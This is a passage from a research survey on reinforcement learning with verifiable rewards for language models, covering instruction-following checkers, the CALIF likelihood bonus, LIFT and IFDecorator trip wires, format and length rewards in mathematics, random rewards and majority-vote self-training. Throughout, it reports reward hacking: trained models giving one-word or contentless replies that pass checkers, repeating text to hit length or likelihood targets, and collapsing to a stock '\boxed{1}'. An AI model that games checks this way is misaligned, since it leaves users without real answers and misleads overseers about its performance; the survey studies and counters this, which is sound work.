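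Shorter replies are not always a symptom of hacking. *SciIF* (2026) examined 48 IFEval prompts that a Qwen3-8B model failed before training with checkers and passed afterwards. The gains clustered in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text, such as a friendly introduction when the user asked for only the answer. But the same pressure can also remove the answer. *p1* (2026) prints a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each request, that was produced by reinforcement learning on IFBench. It includes the line "Do not add explanations, opinions, or deviations", which suits a yes-or-no question but not a request for an explanation.

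### Five controlled training runs

To isolate the effect of the reward, Yoon and colleagues trained models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B. With checkers as the only reward, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with declines in all five settings.

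In the five runs, word constraints, such as limits on repetition, brought the largest rise in satisfaction, the largest fall in quality and much shorter replies. The gap in pass rates between empty and faithful replies was probably also widest for these constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found that Tulu 3 8B passed only 7.0% of IFBench's word constraints before training on checkers, against 35.2% of its format constraints, whereas a one-word reply never breaks a limit on repetition.

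But even replies that already passed before training got worse. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both before and after training, compared with 2.05 on those it passed only afterwards. One prompt that it passed both times asked what a Python function does, with no word used more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a short, correct explanation within the limit, which the judge rated 7. After training, it replied "config", which also passed but was rated 1.

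There are two plausible reasons for this. A habit learned on hard constraints can spread to easy ones through shared parameters. Also, a type of reply that passes once may not pass reliably. If the model's explanations stay within the limit only 60% of the time, for example, a single word still earns more reward on average.

The compiler-only translator collapsed completely, giving one false theorem for every problem. This training did not cause the same collapse, because no single reply can pass every check when one prompt requires 972 words and another forbids repetition. The model still has to read the constraint, and it often takes its filler from the request as well. "Config", for example, comes from the code in the prompt. When a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model listed the four terms with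 the right marks between them and defined none. Because these replies depend on the input, a test that only looked for identical outputs across prompts would miss them.

### The term the checkers leave out

For a request x, its constraints c and a reply y, the split that Yoon and colleagues make with Bayes' rule is

p(y|x, c) = p(c|y, x) · p(y|x) / p(c|x).

The denominator does not involve y, so it makes no difference to which reply is best. Taking logarithms, the best reply maximises

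log p(c|y, x) + log p(y|x).

The checkers stand in for the first term only, so "config" and a proper explanation score the same.

The obvious correction is to put the second term back, using the reference policy to estimate it. The system shows it the request without the constraints and records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. Yoon and colleagues average the logarithms:

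ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t),

where |y| is the number of tokens, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it.

The average departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the sum, but the sum would favour very short replies. A hundred-token explanation with an average of −1.5 per token adds up to −150, while a two-token reply with an average of −6 adds up to only −12 and would score much higher. Dividing by length ranks the explanation first.

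It also gives the model a new way to earn reward without answering the request. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that rose with ℓ, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because a phrase becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times. The repetitive text was likely given the request but did not answer it. Average reply length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and quality fell to 1.91, worse than with checkers alone.

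### CALIF: a bonus with an upper limit

Their fix, *Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following* (CALIF), rewards replies whose likelihood is in a normal range and does not encourage the model to push it higher. Before training, the reference policy writes two replies to each prompt, one with the request's constraints and one without. The system computes ℓ for both replies against the request alone. The constrained reply gives a lower bound ℓ₀, which roughly measures how well the model kept to the subject under the constraints before training. The unconstrained reply gives an upper bound ℓ₁, the likelihood of a natural answer.

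During training, the reward for a new reply depends on where its own ℓ falls:

- Below ℓ₀, the reply keeps its reward from the checkers and gets nothing more.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it gets a bonus of 0.1, provided that it satisfied at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, its whole reward is zero, even if it met every constraint.

If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the system gives no bonus for that prompt and applies only the upper bound. The method needs no judge, since engineers usually already keep the reference policy in memory for the KL penalty.

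The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part does.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checkers plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
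| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model returned to very short replies. Without the upper bound, replies grew longer and quality slipped.

It is surprising that so small a bonus works, because an empty reply that passes still earns 1, far more than a good answer that breaks the constraint. The bonus worked even when Yoon and colleagues cut it to 0.001, probably because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose that all eight replies in a group pass and half of them get the bonus. With checkers alone, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The bonus puts half the replies slightly above the group's average and half slightly below. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the size of the bonus, so the model is now trained towards answering.

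Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, a little over two fifths of the gain from checker-only training. Average quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it began. In direct comparisons by a judge model, CALIF's replies beat those from checker-only training 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Yoon and colleagues also took 45 measurements across the five models on three benchmarks with broader criteria than the training checkers. CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of them, while checker-only training did so in 14. These results are better evidence than the IFBench ratings because the benchmarks' criteria cover both the constraints and the content of the reply.

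The method assumes that the original model answers reasonably well. Its lower bound is the quality of that model's answers under the constraint, so it mostly prevents decline, and a quality of 4.59 out of 10 is still poor.

### Raising the KL penalty

Yoon and colleagues tested a simpler repair, a stronger KL penalty, by training Qwen3-1.7B on checkers alone with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05. Quality improved as β rose, but when it was back to its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 with slightly better quality, and it kept most of its advantage without a KL penalty.

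The KL penalty compares the new policy with the old one on the full prompt, including the constraints. If the old model rarely met a constraint, any reply that meets it is unusual, so the penalty discourages skilful answers as well as empty ones. CALIF checks only whether the reply would be a normal answer to the request.

### Putting the request into the reward

Goldstein and colleagues changed the training tasks so that the reward covers content as well as form. Each task in their set, LIFT-Train, requires a document on a topic from Wikipedia, usually with an outline. A program can check some of the constraints. Others state what a section must discuss, and a judge model checks whether it does. For example, the history section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships must trace the event's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German.

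They trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train and, separately, on IFTrain. Under IFTrain, the median reply to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. The share of replies with fewer than 30 words and a score of at least 0.8 reached 28.5% by step 180 and 38% by step 390. Under LIFT-Train, that share stayed at zero, and median length never fell below 389 words. The table gives benchmark scores out of 100 after 180 steps.

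| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Bench is the test set that goes with LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside benchmarks that also assess content. Each kind of training mostly improved the scores it had trained for. IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points and lowered the AdvancedIF score by 1.8, while LIFT-Train raised each by less than a point. The differences on the two outside benchmarks are too small to be strong evidence, and the response lengths are better evidence. The LIFT-Bench score also rose slightly after IFTrain. A model that gave one-word replies to every prompt would have failed that test, so the model seems to have given them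 mostly to prompts like those in IFTrain, much as in OLMo 3.

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is confounded, because LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in format and subject matter as well as in its reward, and a request for a whole document invites a long reply. As a control, they trained on a version with no outlines, where the constraints apply to the whole text and the prompts look like IFTrain's. Replies stayed healthy there too, so the outlines were probably not responsible. But the topics were still different, and the prompts still asked for documents. A run that kept those prompts and removed only the content requirements from the reward would have settled the question, but they reported no such run.

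According to Goldstein and colleagues, a LIFT reply that meets every formatting constraint but has no real content scores close to zero. Their scoring formula is more generous. In a task without an outline, the score is the plain average across all constraints, so with one keyword rule and one content requirement, a reply that uses the keyword but has no real content earns 0.5. This still changes what the model learns, because such a reply no longer has an advantage over a good essay that misses the keyword, which also earns 0.5, and an essay that satisfies both earns 1.

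The judge does not have to be very strict for this to work. On 305 human-labelled examples, it accepted 221 of the 227 sections that met their requirement, but also 45 of the 78 that did not. Presumably many of those 45 were near misses. A judge that accepts a weak paragraph on the origins of a tournament can still reject a reply that has no such paragraph. When Goldstein and colleagues showed the same judge the entire prompt and reply instead of the relevant part, it accepted 68 of the 78 that did not meet their requirement.

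### Intent checks, bonuses and trip wires

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach. A judge model infers what the user wanted and checks whether the reply provides it, and the reply earns a reward only if it passes this intent check and all the others. How a repair combines the two signals matters as much as the signals themselves. The table below gives the rewards for a prompt with one checkable constraint, assuming that the judge or likelihood test correctly separates empty replies from faithful ones.

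| Reward | Empty reply that passes | Faithful reply that passes | Faithful reply that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues' reward-model bonus | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| CALIF, or a judge's bonus of 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| LIFT, with one content requirement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IFDecorator | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under both kinds of bonus, an empty reply still earns more than a real attempt that breaks the constraint. If the model cannot yet write a good reply that passes, the reward therefore favors not answering. LIFT and IFDecorator remove this incentive, but they depend on a judge for every reward, and learned judges have biases.

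*VerIF* (2025) drew 64 replies to each IFEval prompt from two models. The chance that at least one passed was more than 20% higher than the chance that a single reply did. So models can often already write a reply that passes, although the checkers could not measure how many of the passing replies were worth reading.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with bonuses from a judge. Either the original model served as its own judge, or a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the judging. A reply got the extra 0.1 if the judge rated it above that judge's average rating.

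| Model and source of bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, own judgement | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, own judgement | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge gave both models their best quality ratings, and training with CALIF gave them their best constraint satisfaction. The quality ratings somewhat favour the judges, because the training judges used the same instructions as the judge that produced the final ratings. With the three broader benchmarks included, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tulu 3 8B and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. CALIF also takes less compute, because it does not need a judge to write out a score for every reply.

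To detect hacking independently of the reward, Guo and colleagues added trap prompts, which they call *trip wires*, and listed known shortcuts for each. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and catches a model that returns the literal placeholder "<<title>>". Others catch dummy list entries, trivial repetition and section markers with nothing between them. The results never enter the reward, so training puts no pressure on the model to evade detection.

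When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on rule-based checks alone, the share of trap prompts that detected a shortcut rose as high as 65.74%. In the main comparison, the intent check cut this rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, and it still helped when the judge was only a 7-billion-parameter model. A KL penalty without the intent check left the rate high, in line with Yoon and colleagues' results. IFEval accuracy alone would have favored training without the intent check, which reached 90.0%, higher than any model trained with the check.

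Trip wires catch only the shortcuts their designers anticipated. "Paragraph 1, Paragraph 2" would trigger one, but "China" would probably get through because it copies no placeholder and repeats nothing.

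## Rewards for format and length in mathematics and chat

A reward for length or format, like one from a compiler, does not depend on the task input. A reply of the right length can be about anything, and a properly formatted answer of 7 earns the reward whatever the problem was. Most models trained on these rewards still kept answering the question, and many answered it better than before, so blindness to the input does not by itself ruin training. The translator trained only on compiler feedback, by contrast, settled on a stock output.

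### Chat models trained on length alone

Developers often train chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Early work mostly used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, the forerunner of GRPO. Replies usually get longer during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions with long answers), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as the preferences) and RLCD (conversations in which a model wrote both the better and worse replies).

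The team sorted replies by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket, so that length could not account for the difference. Gains within buckets made up only 2.0% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The rest came from a shift to longer replies. The WebGPT figure is rough because few trained replies were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share from gains within buckets was still only 15.1%. Stack replies were already near the length limit before training, so they could not get much longer.

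Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that contains nothing but length:

r(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the reply and L is a target of 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls in a straight line on either side. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the new replies to those of the starting model, with average length in brackets. The starting model's own replies averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

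| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight replies, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Judges of this kind may favor long replies, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight replies from the untrained model produced longer text than training on the length reward did, yet won only about half the time. Training on length therefore also changed something other than length.

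Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, which are improbable under the reference policy. A longer reply then incurs the smallest penalty when it adds something the starting model might plausibly have said about the question. This fits the exact solution for a blind reward, in which the output depends on the input only through the reference policy. Without the penalty, RLCD replies overshot the target and lost their advantage. The penalty helped far less with constraint checkers, probably because the original model can produce a longer answer more easily than one that meets an awkward constraint.

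### Boxed answers of moderate length

Software that scores mathematics has to find the final answer in a page of working, so prompts usually ask the model to put it in a box, written `\boxed{}`. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward based only on this format. An output earned 1 if it contained a box whose contents a symbolic algebra program accepted as valid mathematics, and 0 otherwise, including when the box was empty. `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` would therefore earn 1 on any problem.

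Their other reward adds a term for length. Let u be the length of the output as a fraction of the maximum, and p the fraction at which the reward peaks, normally 0.5. The length term is

R(u) = 1 − (1 − u/p)² for u ≤ p,

R(u) = 1 − 2((u − p)/(1 − p))² for u > p.

The length reward R(u), where u is the fraction of the allowed length used, rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at half the limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. An output with a valid box earns 1 + R(u). An output without one earns R(u) or 0, whichever is lower, so length alone never earns a positive reward. A boxed answer earns 1.36 if it uses a tenth of the allowed length, 2 if it uses half, and 0 if it runs to the limit.

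Xin and colleagues trained six models on 17,000 problems, using GRPO with groups of eight and a β of 0.001. For comparison, they also trained each model with a correctness reward, which checks the final answer against an answer key. The scores are averages over the benchmarks AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
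| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematics | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics version | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points with the format reward, compared with 16.4 with the correctness reward. About 85% of the improvement came within roughly the first 15 steps, and the format-only run barely changed over the rest of its 100 steps. Under the combined reward, outputs first became shorter as the model dropped redundant text, then grew by 14% on average while accuracy kept rising.

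The lead of 56.8 over 53.0 is weak evidence that the blind reward works better. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, and solving two more of them accounts for more than half of the lead. The safer conclusion is that the blind reward roughly matched the correctness reward on this model.

On DeepSeek-Math-7B, rewarding format alone worked as well as rewarding correctness. It produced 59% of the correctness gain for the Llama model and 44% for the Mistral model, whose MATH-500 score rose only from 51.4 to 52.0. Adding a length reward raised these shares to 85% and 88%. Xin and colleagues report higher figures, 92% and 97%, because they divide one final score by the other, which includes what the models could already do before training.

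### Why the mathematics survived

Xin and colleagues found that 87.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 outputs had a valid box before training. An empty output such as `\boxed{1}` always passes, so the gap in pass rates between empty and other outputs was at most about 13 percentage points. For the Lean translators, it was more than 90. Under the update rule from the worked example, ten updates would raise the share of empty outputs from 1% to about 3.5% with the smaller gap and to 99% with the larger one. The actual gap also narrowed quickly, since 96.3% of outputs had a valid box by the end of format-only training.

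The model could close the gap this way because it could add a box to the end of a real solution. Solving the problem first does not lower the reward from this grader. Similarly, the models that Egashira and colleagues trained still worked through their math problems after opening with "Certainly". A rule that no word may appear more than four times in a chapter is different because it affects every sentence.

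This explains why format training did little harm, but answer accuracy also rose in the same sampling test, from 61.7% to 70.1%, even though the grader was blind. Most of this gain may have come from the model putting more of its answers in valid boxes. If an answer counts as correct only when it has a valid box, about 71% of boxed answers were correct before training. At that rate, the increase in boxes alone would have raised accuracy to about 68%, which is roughly three quarters of the gain. The correctness reward raised accuracy to 74.0% with slightly fewer valid boxes, so it must have improved the answers themselves by much more.

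Results with many attempts also suggest that the model already had the necessary ability before training. Given 64 tries at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once, both before training and after format-only training. Correctness training raised the figure only to 94.4%.

Xin and colleagues got nearly the same result without reinforcement learning. They sampled the model's own outputs, discarded those with a bad format and trained the model to imitate the rest, which gave 71.3% accuracy. Imitating worked solutions from a dataset gave 51.3%, worse than no training at all. With a small β, the exact solution for a blind reward is the reference policy restricted to outputs that pass, and training on the model's own filtered outputs approximates that policy directly. The filtered policy is good at mathematics if the reference policy is.

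The stall after 15 steps also follows from the pass rates. If outputs pass independently 87.3% of the time, all eight in a group pass about a third of the time, and the group provides no training signal. At 96.3%, this happens in about three quarters of groups. Adding a length term to the reward restores the signal, because eight outputs with valid boxes rarely all get the same score for length.

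Scoring rules can exaggerate gains of this kind. In their survey of grader errors, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the method of extracting answers can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of RLVR's improvement on unfamiliar subjects comes from answer format, describes a rule in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the expected answer is a letter from A to E and the extraction step returns something else, the code looks for a letter in the text.

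After training only on mathematics, Xin and colleagues' format-and-length model improved its score for predicting a program's output from 27.5 to 57.6, while correctness training lowered the score to 20.9. This result needs the same kind of check, because the improvement seems more likely to come from stating answers better than from a sudden gain in programming skill.

### Where format and length rewards failed

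Setting the length peak p anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 made little difference, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished between 55.4 and 57.4. With p at 1.0, which always favored longer outputs, outputs soon hit the length limit, often before reaching the answer. With p at 0.1, outputs shrank throughout training, and accuracy rose briefly, then declined.

A grader that checks the answer can still have this problem. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward from earlier work that adds the fraction of the length limit used to the reward for correctness, even when the answer is wrong. By step 54, the system was cutting off 52.9% of outputs, and accuracy had fallen badly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1. A model that solves half its problems using a fifth of the limit averages 0.7, while a model that fills the limit on every problem averages 1 without solving any.

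Repetition also appeared under the better-designed length reward. In one test problem, x is the number of dogs that a company assigns or moves between two dog walkers, and the problem states that x is not 0. The right answer is 5, but the trained model set up the wrong equation and got x = 0. It then wrote that it would solve the problem "step by step again", repeated the same algebra, got 0 again and started over. This repetition looks like careful checking, and it brings the output closer to the rewarded length. However, it does not seem to have been common. The average length of the longest repeated passage in an output fell sharply in the first 15 training steps and stayed low, mainly because the model stopped printing stacks of boxes, which it had done before training.

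Policies can satisfy format checks with simpler tricks, though designers usually block the obvious ones, for example by giving no reward for an empty box. Some tricks are harmless, such as the one Gupta and Joshi describe, in which policies learned to append a box because the checker rejected correct answers in other formats. A check for tags around the reasoning is easier to satisfy without content, because it need not require any text between them. Guo and colleagues set one of their trip wires to detect a similar trick, section markers with no content. In the DeepSeek-R1 run, the accuracy reward presumably discouraged empty reasoning, since a model that skips the working gets more hard problems wrong.

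### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that depended on neither the task input nor the output. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal odds. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong one raised it by 24.1, and a format reward for any non-empty `\boxed{}` expression raised it by 13.8.

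A random reward passes every kind of output at the same rate, so the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts drift in no particular direction. Results on other models were closer to this prediction. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained far less on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model. Its score there changed by between −0.4 and 4.5 points under every reward except the one for correct answers.

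Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to a behavior they call *code reasoning*. In 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, the untrained model wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

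Two experiments support a causal link between using Python and accuracy. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning, to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the grader rewarded only boxed answers without Python. However, this restriction also took away the model's best method, and that loss may have hidden any benefit from better formatting.

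OLMo2-7B-SFT, by contrast, wrote code 98% of the time and was worse at mathematics when it did. Rewarding any response with a boxed answer lowered its score, but rewarding only responses with a boxed answer and no Python raised it by 8.9 points. Neither grader takes the problem as input, so the effect depended on which of the model's habits the reward encouraged.

### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

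None of this explains how random rewards can favour code. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm can reuse a batch of outputs for several updates, and it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches that cap at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it because the cap would be 108%. Clipping therefore blocks increases less often for common tokens than for rare ones, which could strengthen the model's common habits even when rewards are random.

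In their main comparison, which ran for 650 steps, a run with clipping improved, while runs with clipping disabled in three different ways did not. But when they repeated the runs without clipping, some improved and some declined, seemingly by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, ran more trials on the same model and found nearly the opposite, that accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

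Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio does not settle whether clipping matters, because under random rewards the ordinary signal pushes in no consistent direction, and a much smaller push that always favours common tokens could still add up over hundreds of steps. The repeated runs are better evidence than the ratio. Xin and colleagues also turned clipping off in one format-and-length run, which still reached an average of 55.0, so clipping is not needed for gains from that reward.

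Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers it had already seen because of *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the data a model originally learned from. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than both models, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

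The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that the base model scored much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from spurious rewards only raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template.

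Other evidence also suggests that the starting score was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

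Contamination explains the gains from format rewards less well. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath, where Wu's team had found little or no sign of memorisation. The average score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward, to 18.8 with the format and length reward, and to 16.3 with the correctness reward. The model's poor formatting before training can account for these gains more easily than memorised answers can.

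The third explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of what they produce is already right. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when the training problems were harder.

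This shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The theory behind the claim is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues show that if n of a group's G outputs are correct, the correct outputs lose an expected advantage of n(G − n)/G when a coin toss replaces an accurate grader. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are. The larger problem is that the formula measures how much guidance the coin toss removes. A strong model needs less guidance, but that alone doesn't explain why it would improve.

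### Random rewards on unfinished models

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, the newest study, challenges all three accounts. It took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in the original training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised. Near the end of the main training stage, a copy that solved 2.5% of the problems gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Soon after the start of the next stage, which used more high-quality and task-focused text, a copy that solved 13.5% gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

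Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues found no benefit for the finished OLMo 2 model and why Wu and colleagues found no reliable benefit for Qwen on clean arithmetic.

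To test whether a model gains because its outputs are mostly right, the researchers saved a set of outputs with their coin tosses and trained both copies on them. When the later copy had written the outputs, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy 0.6. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the outputs and something in the model that learned from them. It is also hard to call a model strong if it solves only 13.5% of problems.

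In another experiment, the researchers replaced each mathematics problem in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23% at any point. Because the first set of prompts contained no problems and the rewards carried no information about the model's answers, training must have made existing skills easier to use. The researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

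Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as unresolved, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. They recommend that researchers test more than one model family, use benchmarks newer than the model, and report what random and format rewards achieve in the same setup. Xin and colleagues did most of this but reported no run with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from rewarding the box and how much the Qwen models would have gained from random rewards.

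## Rewards for agreeing with the model's own majority answer

Part of the gain from format rewards came from abilities the models already had. Majority-vote rewards use the same abilities and also need no answer key. The grader treats a model's most common answer across many attempts at a question as correct, because that answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way. Each training step took 16 questions and treated each of them as follows:

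1. The model writes 32 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and skips any solution without one.
3. The most common answer becomes the label.
4. Solutions that end in the label earn 1 and the others earn 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update follows.

Suppose the right answer is 8, but of 32 solutions, 14 end in 12, ten end in 8, and the other eight each end in a different answer. The 14 wrong solutions get a reward of 1 and the ten right ones get 0, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12. The same rule would make the model more likely to answer 8 if the counts for 8 and 12 were swapped. The grader cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the solutions only with each other, not with the question. The majority answer used as the label also comes from the current model, so it can change as the model changes.

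### Doubled accuracy, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets from mathematics competitions. At its peak, accuracy was roughly double the original model's. Some of this gain may not depend on voting, since random rewards also raised this model's scores. Voting did about as well as training on the true answers when the model trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 from past AIME competitions.

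The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model ended its response to every prompt with `\boxed{1}`, surrounded by meaningless text. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and so did Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems when it trained for more than two passes through them.

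When accuracy fell, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose suddenly. The reward rose because the samples now agreed. Engineers can monitor both measurements during training because neither needs true answers. High agreement alone is a weaker warning, because agreement also rises when a model learns to solve problems reliably. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under true labels. Accuracy levelled off at about step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling.

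The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and kept the version of the model that did best on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. Early stopping keeps the gain but does not add to it, and it requires some known answers.

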